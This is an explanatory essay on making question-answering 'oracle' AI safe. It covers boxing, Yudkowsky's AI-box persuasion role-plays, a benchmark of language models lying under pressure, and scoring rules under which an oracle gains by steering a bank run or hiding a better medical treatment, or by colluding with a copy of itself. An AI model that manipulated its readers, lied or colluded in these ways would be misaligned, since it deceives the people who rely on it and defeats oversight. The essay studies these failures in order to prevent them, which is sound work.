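# Safe question-answering AI: counterfactual oracles, myopic objectives and Scientist AI

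## What is an oracle AI, and what would make its answers honest?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended way of affecting the world is the content of its answers. People ask it questions and it returns text or numbers. It has no robot arm, no email account and no way to run programs on other machines. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Most writers on oracles have in mind a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The idea is attractive because such a system might supply a cure or a forecast while people keep every decision about what to do with it.

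Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* and found that even a system this narrow presents considerable difficulties. Stuart Armstrong's shorter *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* covers the same ground and contains most of the early arguments for oracles and many of the arguments against them.

### Why an oracle looked safer than an AI that acts

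Armstrong distinguishes the oracle from two other kinds of superintelligence: "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and sovereign AIs, which pursue their own goals. A system with access to a factory has countless physical ways to escape human control, and denying it the factory removes them. Armstrong trusts the crudest precautions most, since a very clever system might hack an advanced lock but, without limbs, could not kick down a wall.

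His more interesting argument is that people with different values would want the same kind of safe oracle. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmentalists each set out to build a safe autonomous AI, each group would have to give the system most of its own values, and the results would differ wildly. But they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. Human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that specifies them would be very long, so Armstrong thinks a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI.

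Armstrong does not ask readers to take this too literally, and they shouldn't. People can agree on what an oracle should do without knowing how to build one. Even "stay in the box" requires definitions of the system (does a slightly altered copy count?), the box, and staying in, which must allow waste heat to leave but not a laser beam. Later in the same paper, Armstrong concedes that writing a safe goal for an oracle is not much simpler than writing one for an AI in general.

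### Why a locked box is not enough

Armstrong imagines boxing the oracle in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) inside a concrete bunker surrounded by explosives. But the oracle is useless unless its answers leave the box, and people then act on those answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the box is perfect and find that the problem remains, because the oracle can still affect the world through its answers.

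The obvious way for a boxed AI to escape is to persuade someone to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the part of a boxed AI against volunteers who stood to gain $10 by refusing to release him. He persuaded three of the five to let him out. Five role-plays with such low stakes prove little about trained staff guarding a dangerous machine, but an AI might also be more persuasive than a human.

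An oracle could also do harm without leaving its box. It could design a useful machine with a flaw that nobody detects, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. One of Armstrong's remedies is to limit how much information the oracle can output. If it can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, against roughly 10 bits for a probability to three figures, so a manipulative message takes much longer to get through. But Armstrong points out that this limit does nothing about the plain meaning of the answer. A government that asks which of two reactor designs to build, and follows the reply, commits itself to decades of policy on the basis of one bit.

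Spot checks have a similar weakness. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then testing a random thousand of the oracle's answers. This would give a good estimate of how often the oracle states falsehoods. But the restriction would exclude the questions people would want a superintelligence to answer, and the test would miss an oracle that chooses among several true answers to get the effect it prefers.

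### Honest, accurate and harmless answers

If confinement cannot make the system safe, safety has to come from whatever determines which answer it gives. The questioner wants answers that are honest, accurate and harmless. An honest answer reports what the system believes, an accurate one rests on a correct belief, and a harmless one does no damage when people act on it.

Suppose a village asks an oracle whether its well contains arsenic, and the oracle's data come from a laboratory with a faulty instrument. The oracle concludes that the well is clean and says so, and people drink arsenic. Its answer is honest, but neither accurate nor harmless. If the instrument worked, the oracle would correctly report arsenic, but its honest and accurate answer would still kill people if the villagers turned to a river that carries cholera. Now suppose the instrument is faulty again and the oracle's goal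 is to sell bottled water. It believes the well is clean but says that it contains arsenic. This answer is dishonest, even though it happens to be true and saves the village.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as honest if it states only what it believes, "undeluded" if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore always truthful. The bottled-water oracle shows that a true statement does not prove the speaker is honest.

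Evans and colleagues would ascribe to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the honest answer more precisely, as the one the system itself considers most probable. Applying either definition requires finding out what the system considers probable. Often nobody can, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that the concept of honesty then has no operational definition.

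One partial remedy is to ask a model about the same fact both neutrally and under pressure to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with 30 language models, using simple facts such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They established each model's belief with neutral questions, which they repeated to check for consistency, then used a "pressure prompt" to give the model a reason to make a false statement about the same fact. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, but did not count evasive answers as lies. Among the ten models for which they list rates, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

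The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Some of the prompts also asked for text that would deceive a third party, in which case a "lie" may amount to following instructions. Still, accuracy and honesty moved in opposite directions, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

If honesty only means saying what one believes, it has a loophole. A system rewarded both for honesty and for stating a convenient falsehood can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". It is one of their reasons for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which an outsider can check without knowing what the system believes. Another way to close the loophole is to restrict where beliefs may come from. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues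 (2026) require an honest predictor to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. They also require it to be non-strategic, meaning that its outputs depend on its prior assumptions, model class and data, and not on any preference about what the answer will bring about. Such a predictor can still be wrong, but a company that sells bottled water could not train it to sincerely believe that every well is poisoned.

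Under either approach, an honest answer can still be harmful. A correct and sincere recipe for a nerve agent, for example, would be extremely harmful. The Singapore document accordingly treats honesty as something developers must balance against the risk of giving out harmful information.

### From evidence to belief

Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to report a posterior belief, which is the set of probabilities that results from updating prior probabilities on the data by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose that one in ten wells in the district contains arsenic, so the prior probability that the village's well is contaminated is 0.1. A test kit turns red for 90% of contaminated wells and 20% of clean ones, and it turns red for the village's sample.

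Out of 1,000 wells like this one, 100 contain arsenic, and 90 of those turn the kit red. The other 900 are clean, and 180 of those turn it red as well. Of the 270 red results, then, 90 come from contaminated wells:

P(arsenic | red) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33

If a second, independent test also turns red, the 0.33 takes the place of the prior and the same calculation gives about 0.69.

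After the first test, the well is still probably clean. An oracle that may only name the most probable answer would honestly reply "clean", but a family that relied on this reply would run a one-in-three risk of drinking arsenic. This is a good reason to ask oracles for probabilities. Any mistake in the prior also makes the posterior wrong. If half the wells in the district contain arsenic, the correct probability after one red result is 0.82, but an oracle that started from 0.1 will honestly report 0.33.

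The calculation uses only the prior, the kit's error rates and the colour of the sample. It ignores how the villagers will react to the number and the price of bottled water. This case is easy because telling the village about arsenic does not change the chemistry of the well, whereas a public forecast of a bank run can start one. It is also easy because the calculation is simple enough to do exactly. A system that assigns probabilities to a vast number of statements about the world can only approximate its posterior, and a trained network's approximation may be poor.

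### Predicting an agent and being one

An oracle slants its answers towards an outcome only if something in it favours that outcome. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview published by the research organisation LawZero, divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and favour behaviour that leads to them, as a chess engine favours moves that lead to a win. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three. According to LawZero, removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk.

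In these terms, the early work on boxing tried to take away affordances. It could never remove all of them, because an oracle can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. That leaves goal-directedness, which is harder to define. Fornasiere and colleagues count an ordinary classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) as having no goal, but say that a classifier with double weight on one category does have a preference. This seems too broad a use of "preference". A spam filter weighted this way will label too many messages as spam, but it will not act to increase the amount of spam in the world, and the worry about oracles is that they might act to change the world in that way.

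Their distinction between predicting an agent and being one is more useful. A program that estimates how likely a grandmaster is to make each possible move has to model plans, traps and bluffs, but it isn't trying to win and will predict a blunder as readily as a brilliant move. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that is just as neutral about everything it predicts, including human deception and the effects of its own published answers.

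A detached predictor can easily become part of a system that pursues goals. If a second program plays whichever chess move the predictor rates most probable, the two programs together act as a chess player. Similarly, Fornasiere and colleagues regard a model of human text as having no goal when it merely predicts, but text sampled from it often amounts to goal-directed behaviour because the people who wrote the original text had goals. Developers can also give a model goals directly through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

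Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* reports an older argument that every oracle must have some goal. According to this argument, only a few of the many things a system might believe are correct, so a system with correct beliefs must have selected them, and that selection is an optimisation process with correct belief as its goal. This is right about forming beliefs, but selecting a number to fit the evidence, as the calculation for the well does, is different from selecting an action to make that number come true. Whether a system moves on to selecting actions in this way depends a great deal on what its training rewards.

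### Where the three designs intervene

Armstrong's paper on oracle risks mentions two ways to change an oracle's motivation. Designers could discount future reward heavily, so that the oracle does not plan far ahead, or alter its goal so that it is indifferent to how its answers affect people. Later proposals developed such ideas into specific designs.

A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that a random event hides from every reader. An automatic system grades those answers with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's true belief earns the best expected score. A myopic objective counts reward only for the current answer or within a short, bounded period. In Scientist AI, the design that Bengio and his colleagues are developing at LawZero, training depends only on a prior and a fixed body of data, never on the effects that the predictor's answers have once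 people use them. Bengio and his colleagues see this as a break with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already had preferences. They hope to train one that is very unlikely to form any.

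## Why would a system that only answers questions try to change the world?

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to suffer a run this month, and a training program later rewards the oracle based on how well its forecast matched what happened. The oracle has no other goal. If nobody reads the forecast, the oracle does best by reporting its actual estimate. But if depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their savings, the oracle can also improve its score by choosing a forecast that influences whether the run happens.

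### How a score can reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For yes-or-no questions, a common choice is the quadratic loss, or Brier loss, (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

An oracle that believes the event has probability q expects to lose

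q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures the gap between the oracle's report p and its belief q, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. As long as the forecast has no effect on the event, the oracle cannot change the uncertainty, so it does best by reporting p = q. Any other report has a worse expected score, which makes the Brier rule strictly proper.

After one red test, the village well from the previous section had a one-in-three chance of containing arsenic. If the oracle reports 1/3, its expected Brier loss is 0.222, compared with 0.25 for hedging at 0.5 and 0.333 for a flat "no arsenic". The accurate report therefore has the lowest expected loss of the three, but some other natural-looking rules lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between p and y, reporting 1/3 would give an expected loss of 0.444 and "no arsenic" only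 0.333, so training on that rule would teach the oracle to round its probabilities to 0 or 1.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models. The mathematics of scoring rules therefore applies to how developers already train these models.

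The guarantee of honesty depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and most work since then has kept it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025).

### When the forecast changes the odds

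A prediction is performative if people change the probability of the predicted outcome by acting on the prediction. For example, inflation forecasts affect what people buy, and crime forecasts affect where police go.

Suppose the bank has nervous depositors. If the newspaper prints a forecast of 0, the chance of a run is still 10%, but if it prints a forecast of 1, the chance rises to 90%. In between, the probability rises in a straight line, so a published forecast p makes the true probability

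f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after it has affected the world. Here it has to satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives 0.2p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. This is the only honest forecast, because the oracle can predict that depositors' reaction to any other number would make that number wrong.

To find the oracle's expected loss, put f(p) in place of q in the earlier formula:

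(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = (0.2p − 0.1)² + (0.1 + 0.8p)(0.9 − 0.8p) = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

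The honest forecast has the highest expected loss. If the oracle announces that a run is certain, inaccuracy adds 0.01 to its expected loss, but making the outcome less uncertain reduces that loss by 0.16. The announcement is false, since the chance of a run is then 90%, and manipulative, since an honest forecast would have left the chance at 50%.

Announcing that a run is impossible would score exactly as well, and the bank would probably survive. The Brier loss has no term for whether the bank survives, so an oracle that minimises it will choose whichever outcome it can make more predictable. If a forecast of 1 pushed the chance of a run to 95% instead of 90%, the expected loss would fall to 0.05 and the oracle would forecast a run.

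Few forecasts have this much influence, but weak influence usually distorts the report too. Suppose that the only fixed point is 0.7 and that each extra point on the forecast adds just a fifth of a point to the true probability. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.21. The best-scoring report is about 0.767, which nudges the true probability up to 0.713 and lowers the loss to 0.207. The oracle overstates the risk by about five percentage points for a very small gain. (With influence this weak and a fixed point of exactly 0.5, honesty would win, because a small push in either direction would hardly reduce the uncertainty.)

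### Choosing among true answers

It might seem enough to insist that the oracle report only fixed points. But a question can have several.

Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 70% and panic at anything higher. The chance of a run is 50% if they ignore the forecast and 90% if they panic. Forecasts of 50% and 90% are therefore both fixed points, and either would be honest and accurate. The expected loss is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.09 for a forecast of 90%, so the oracle prints 90% and the depositors panic. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared the oracle's forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

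Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a bank run with three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. They prove that when one fixed point lies between two others, a strictly proper scoring rule always gives at least one of those two a better score. The oracle will therefore never prefer 0.6 to both 0.1 and 0.9, even if the forecast would have settled at 0.6 without any steering. The choice among fixed points is also a problem for Scientist AI.

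*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes the general tendency as a push towards more extreme probabilities, and therefore towards a more predictable world. The worst case Hudson cites is that a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one. Causing deaths is far more extreme than causing a misleading number to appear in a newspaper, and an oracle could only do it if its answers had enormous influence, but the incentive pushes in the same direction.

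Sometimes no fixed point exists. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. An oracle minimises its Brier loss by reporting exactly 0.5, the highest forecast that does not trigger distancing. Its loss is 0.25, and the outbreak goes ahead. A forecast slightly above one half would have prevented the outbreak, but at a slightly higher loss. At least one fixed point must exist if the true probability varies continuously with the forecast, so the problem arises only when the reaction to the forecast jumps.

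### Can a better scoring rule solve the problem?

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule can guarantee that an oracle will report a fixed point. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible public reaction that makes that forecast the only fixed point, yet some other report scores better.

The proof starts by assuming that the public responds to forecasts so obediently that every forecast comes true. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score for honest reporting is a bowl-shaped function of the true probability, so for any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some other forecast has a higher expected score. The proof then makes the public slightly less obedient, so that the true probability always lands a little closer to the original forecast than the report does. The original forecast is now the only fixed point,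 meaning the only forecast that matches the probability it brings about. But such a small change in the public's reaction changes the scores only slightly, so the other forecast still has a higher expected score.

These cases could be unusual, so the paper also considers reactions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. With probability one, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. Under the Brier loss, this is because a small misstatement near a fixed point adds a penalty proportional to the square of its size. The same misstatement shifts the true probability in proportion to its size, which also changes the uncertainty proportionally unless the probability is exactly one half. For a small enough misstatement in the right direction, the benefit from lower uncertainty always exceeds the penalty.

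The paper also gives an upper bound on the distortion. For the Brier loss and two outcomes, the best-scoring report misses the true probability by at most half the strength of the public's reaction. If raising the forecast by ten points never shifts the true probability by more than two points, the strength is 0.2. The oracle will then misstate the probability by at most ten points, and its report will be at most 12.5 points from the fixed point. For other strictly proper rules, the bound on the misstatement is the strength of the reaction multiplied by the steepness of the bowl and divided by its curvature.

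This suggests shrinking the error by choosing a rule whose bowl has a lot of curvature for its steepness. With only two outcomes and a known limit on the oracle's influence, an exponential scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. However, the stakes then vary wildly across the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might never learn to forecast well near 1/2. They prove that any rule that achieves the same precision has similarly uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule, including the exponential one, can push the error below a floor that grows with the oracle's influence. The special rules for two outcomes also don't remove the preference among fixed points, so an oracle trained on one of them would still print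 0.9 and start the run.

The same researchers ran simulations with the Brier rule to see how large the errors might be. In one set, a question had five possible outcomes and a random linear function determined how the forecast changed their probabilities. Of 1,000 such runs, 948 finished in time. The best-scoring report was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, roughly the error of a forecast that puts one outcome seven points too high and another seven points too low. In a quarter of the runs, this distance was above 0.138. The reports were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. Random linear functions are a poor guide to how depositors or voters behave, so I would read little into the exact figures, but they show that the distortion can be large enough to matter to a decision.

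### How it could happen by accident

So far the oracle has had a model of how its readers react and has used it to lower its loss. No developer would set out to build such an oracle, but Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about how one might be built unintentionally.

In Demski's story, a start-up is developing a machine that will predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that its answers will shape events, so several different predictions might each come true, and the machine will need some way to choose among them. An engineer replies that the machine makes no such choice and only learns to reduce its errors. He explains that its answer to a question is the observation it expects, so the probability of the event given the prediction is just the probability of the event given itself. Demski's point is that even a process that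 only reduces errors may favour self-fulfilling predictions, without anyone asking it to. Late in the story, the machine shapes someone's personality at the expense of its short-term accuracy, which is harder to explain as a by-product of error reduction.

The story started an argument about whether ordinary training would have this effect. The answer depends largely on where the data come from. If developers train a model on a fixed archive and then freeze it, its answers cannot change the outcomes used to grade it, so training never rewards it for steering events. If the model instead makes live predictions and training adjusts it according to what happens next, a model that happens to give self-fulfilling answers will make fewer errors, and some kinds of training will therefore keep it.

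A small model from that argument shows that the drift can happen without any planning. Each day a machine predicts either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to how often it has seen each one. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine treats the observed frequencies as fixed facts about the world. If it predicts B on half of the days, B happens on 50.5% of them, so it starts to predict B slightly more often, and this continues until it predicts only B. Predictions of A are almost as self-fulfilling, but a one-point difference in how readily people comply is enough to decide the outcome.

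A predictor may not need to recognise itself in its data to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough. Suppose the oracle has learned that the box on the editor's desk is nearly always right, but not that it is the box. To forecast the bank run, it has to predict the box's forecast. A box that is nearly always right will only give a forecast that remains true once depositors have read it, so the oracle searches for such a forecast, called a fixed point, and reports it.

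Hudson lists other ways a system could come to steer events without being trained to. A model might search possible answers for the one with the best expected score, because its designers built it to or because it learned to. Developers or market competition might favour the models with the best records, and some of those records will be good because the models influenced events. A model trained only on historical data might infer, after deployment, that it can now affect the outcome. Developers might also build powerful models without gradient-based training, which would remove a protection that such training can provide.

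### Training that ignores the forecast's effects

One way to remove the incentive is to reward the system only for answers that nobody reads, as a counterfactual oracle does. But newspapers want to print their forecasts, and several proposals try to make it safe to reward answers that people will read.

The simplest of these concerns how training adjusts the model. Gradient-based training changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. For the nervous depositors, the slope of the expected loss has two parts:

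2(p − f(p)) + 0.8(1 − 2p)

The term 2(p − f(p)) comes from the gap between the report and the true probability. The term 0.8(1 − 2p) comes from the report's effect on the depositors. Suppose the oracle currently reports 0.6, which makes the true probability 0.58. The first term is then +0.04, so raising the report would increase the loss, and training on this term alone should lower the report towards 0.5. But the second term is −0.16, which makes the total −0.12, and training on the total would raise the report until it reached 1.

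A stop-gradient is an instruction to the training program to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating the slope. If the program treats the true probability as a constant, only the +0.04 remains and the report moves towards the fixed point. Developers who train on live outcomes in the most straightforward way get this effect without intending to. The oracle makes a forecast, the bank fails or survives, and the program calculates how a different forecast would have scored against the same outcome.

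Retraining the oracle from scratch after each round works in a similar way. If the oracle first prints 1, runs occur 90% of the time, so it next prints 0.9. The rate then falls to 82%, then 75.6%, and the forecasts approach 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this process always converges if a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the true probability. They prove a related result for prediction markets, where the price settles close to a fixed point if no single trader has much influence.

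If there are several fixed points, the starting point decides which one the oracle reaches. In the example of depositors who panic at 70%, an oracle that starts at 0.6 settles on 0.5, and one that starts at 0.8 settles on 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than selecting a future because it is predictable. That seems right, but the bank may still fail because of where training happened to begin.

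A stop-gradient is also easy to undo by accident. It protects only the step in which the program calculates the slope. Some reinforcement learning methods try out different answers and reinforce those that score well, including any that did so by changing the world. The same problem arises if developers run an automated search over training settings and keep the settings that produce the best record over many forecasts. The search will favour models that steer events to improve their scores, even if each model was trained with a perfect stop-gradient. The paper also acknowledges that, even if every update carries the right incentive, the finished model may pursue a different objective on new questions.

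### Asking about each decision separately

A forecast of infections affects infections only because policymakers react to it, so another approach is to ask for two forecasts, one of how likely many infections are with social distancing and one of how likely they are without it. In the stylised pandemic, where no single forecast could be correct, the pair "0 with distancing, 1 without" is correct whatever the policymakers do. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

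According to Boeken and colleagues, this works when the condition captures every route by which the forecast can affect the outcome, and no hidden factor influences both the condition and the outcome. They prove that meeting these requirements is also the only way to guarantee that a correct forecast exists if one knows only which things can affect which. The requirements are hard to meet in practice. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but leaves the choice of dish open. The oracle could still push him towards a cheap dish by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal.

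Conditional forecasts also give the oracle a new opportunity to manipulate decisions. Suppose a doctor will choose whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of recovery. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If the oracle reports both figures accurately, the doctor chooses A, and the oracle's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it instead reports that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, and the false forecast is never scored because A is never tried. The forecast for B is accurate, and B's outcome is easier to predict than A's, so the oracle's expected loss falls to 0.1875.

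The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who used the logarithmic score and reached the same conclusion. In 2010 they proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the decision maker picks the option she would prefer if she knew the truth. The doctor can get around this by occasionally choosing at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but then she must be willing to give some patients a treatment she believes is terrible. She can also reward the oracle in proportion to how good the outcome is for the patient, but then someone must write down a formula for what counts as good, and part of the appeal of an oracle was that nobody would have to.

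Boeken and colleagues prove a more general impossibility result and suggest another solution, scoring only the divergence between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. The oracle would be penalized for the gap (p − q)² but not for the uncertainty q(1 − q). It would then gain nothing from making the world more predictable, and all fixed points would score equally well. However, measuring the gap for a yes-or-no event with the Brier rule requires two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same published forecast, because the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages out to (p − q)². A hospital that treats many similar patients could collect such pairs, but a newspaper that writes about one bank could not.

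### Predictors that compete

Hudson keeps the conditional forecasts but asks two or more predictors for them, then scores each against the others. With two predictors and the Brier rule, each receives the other's loss minus its own on whichever action the decision maker takes, so the scores always add up to zero. If both predictors know the true probabilities and report them, each scores zero whether the doctor chooses treatment A or B, so neither has an incentive to influence the choice.

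The doctor also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main result she is "optimistic", meaning that she believes the most favourable forecast she has received for each treatment. Suppose one predictor again forecasts that A cures only 20%, while the other honestly forecasts 50%. The doctor believes the higher forecast and chooses A. The dishonest predictor's expected loss is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so it scores −0.09. If both forecast 20%, the doctor chooses B and each scores zero, but either could have scored +0.09 by giving the true figure for A. Exaggerating B doesn't help a predictor's score either. A predictor that forecasts a 60% cure rate for B leads the doctor to choose B, then scores −0.1225 when the patients' results come in.

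Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no predictor could do better by changing its own report. Among rules that treat all predictors, all actions and all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise unless developers build them in deliberately.

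A decision maker who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average all the forecasts instead, but with three or more predictors this weakens the guarantee. The predictors may all understate how good the best action is, in which case no single honest report can raise the average enough to correct the error. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes also remain largely untested, unless the decision maker sometimes chooses at random among the options she finds acceptable. She can handle a large number of options by repeatedly asking the predictors to compare one half of the remaining options with the other, which finds the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons.

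Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The training gradient deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision. Without a countermeasure, models became very accurate about the actions they induced the decision maker to take and much less accurate about all the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both the models' accuracy and the quality of the decisions kept improving.

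A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared a stop-gradient with two versions of zero-sum scoring. Scoring a model against an exact copy of itself had about the same effect as the stop-gradient, as expected, since the two produce nearly identical updates. Scoring it against a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suspects that disagreements between the two versions led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The results are encouraging, but the environment was very simple, and Hudson names more realistic tests as the next step.

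The theory also assumes that all the predictors have the true probabilities, and the guarantee can fail when one is better informed than another. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 40%. One predictor has these figures, but its rival's best estimates are 30% for A and only 5% for B. If both report honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the better-informed predictor scores 0.04, the square of its rival's 20-point error. If it instead reports 30% for A, the doctor chooses B, where the rival's error is 35 points, and it scores 0.1225. The better-informed predictor therefore scores higher by hiding the better treatment. Hudson's mismatched models did not become dishonest in the experiments, but nothing in the setup gave one of them a lasting advantage in knowledge. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work.

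Collusion is a different kind of failure. Predictors that care only about their scores have little to gain from it. Their scores add up to zero, so they cannot all gain from a shared lie, and each would gain by betraying the others. They also cannot enforce an agreement by threatening revenge, because a predictor that knows the truth and reports it never expects a score below zero. But if both say that A cures 20%, each still scores zero, the same as if both had been honest. Two predictors that both wanted the doctor to use B for some reason other than their scores could therefore tell this lie without lowering their scores, provided that each trusted the other to go along with it. Two copies of one model would be well placed to do so, since they would have the same aims and could expect each other to reason the same way.

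## How does a counterfactual oracle remove the reason to manipulate its readers?

An oracle that forecasts a bank run can raise its score by steering depositors, because the score depends on what they do after reading the forecast. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) proposed scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. The oracle has to make each forecast before anyone knows whether it will be read.

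### The sealed answer

Suppose the newspaper's editor wants to know whether the bank will suffer a run this month. She first turns her question into a number, F, that a machine can record later, such as 1 if there is a run before the end of the month and 0 if there isn't. The oracle writes down its forecast, o, and the system stores it where nobody can see it. A random device then decides whether the forecast will ever be shown to anyone. Armstrong uses the term "erasure event", or E, for the case in which it stays hidden, and gives E a low probability. This example uses one in a hundred.

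If erasure happens, the editor doesn't receive the forecast. An automatic system waits until the end of the month, checks whether there was a run, and scores the stored forecast with a proper scoring rule. If erasure doesn't happen, the oracle immediately receives a reward of zero and its episode (the period over which its reward counts) ends. The editor reads and prints the forecast only after that.

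Armstrong writes the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is the scoring rule and I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. If erasure has probability ε, the oracle's expected reward is

ε × (expected score if nobody reads o) + (1 − ε) × 0

The second term is zero whatever the forecast contains, so the oracle has no reason to prefer a forecast that would terrify depositors over one that would calm them, or the reverse. The first term depends on the forecast only through its accuracy, since a forecast that nobody reads cannot affect the bank.

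Suppose the chance of a run is 30% in a month when the newspaper prints no forecast. Printing a forecast of 0 instead would reassure the nervous depositors and lower the chance to 10%. The expected Brier loss after an erasure is then (o − 0.3)² + 0.21. An ordinary oracle could lower its loss by making the depositors more predictable, but after an erasure the loss from uncertainty is 0.21 whatever the oracle writes.

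| Forecast | Expected loss if scored after publication | Expected loss if scored after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.226 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Predicting that a run is certain was one of the two best forecasts for the ordinary oracle, but it is the worst for the counterfactual oracle. The low probability of erasure multiplies every loss in the last column by 0.01, which makes the losses small but doesn't change their order.

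The editor can ask the oracle many questions at once. Armstrong adds up the scores and multiplies the total by the same I_E. Answers can be any length, because the design's safety doesn't depend on keeping them short.

### What the users have to do

The oracle forecasts what happens in the month after an erasure, so how people behave in those rare months determines its forecasts in all the others. If the editor responds to an erasure by asking again the next morning, she will probably get a second forecast and print it. The oracle then has to account for the effects of that second forecast when it makes the first. Armstrong therefore requires her to wait until the question has resolved before she asks it again.

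A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, asked why the oracle could not assume that all its future answers would go unread too, so that the editor could ask as often as she liked. Armstrong replied that this would base every answer on an extremely strange world. If the erasure probability is 0.01, the chance of ten erasures in a row is 1 in 10²⁰, and the people in that world would probably be frustrated and behave oddly. He would rather make single erasures rarer.

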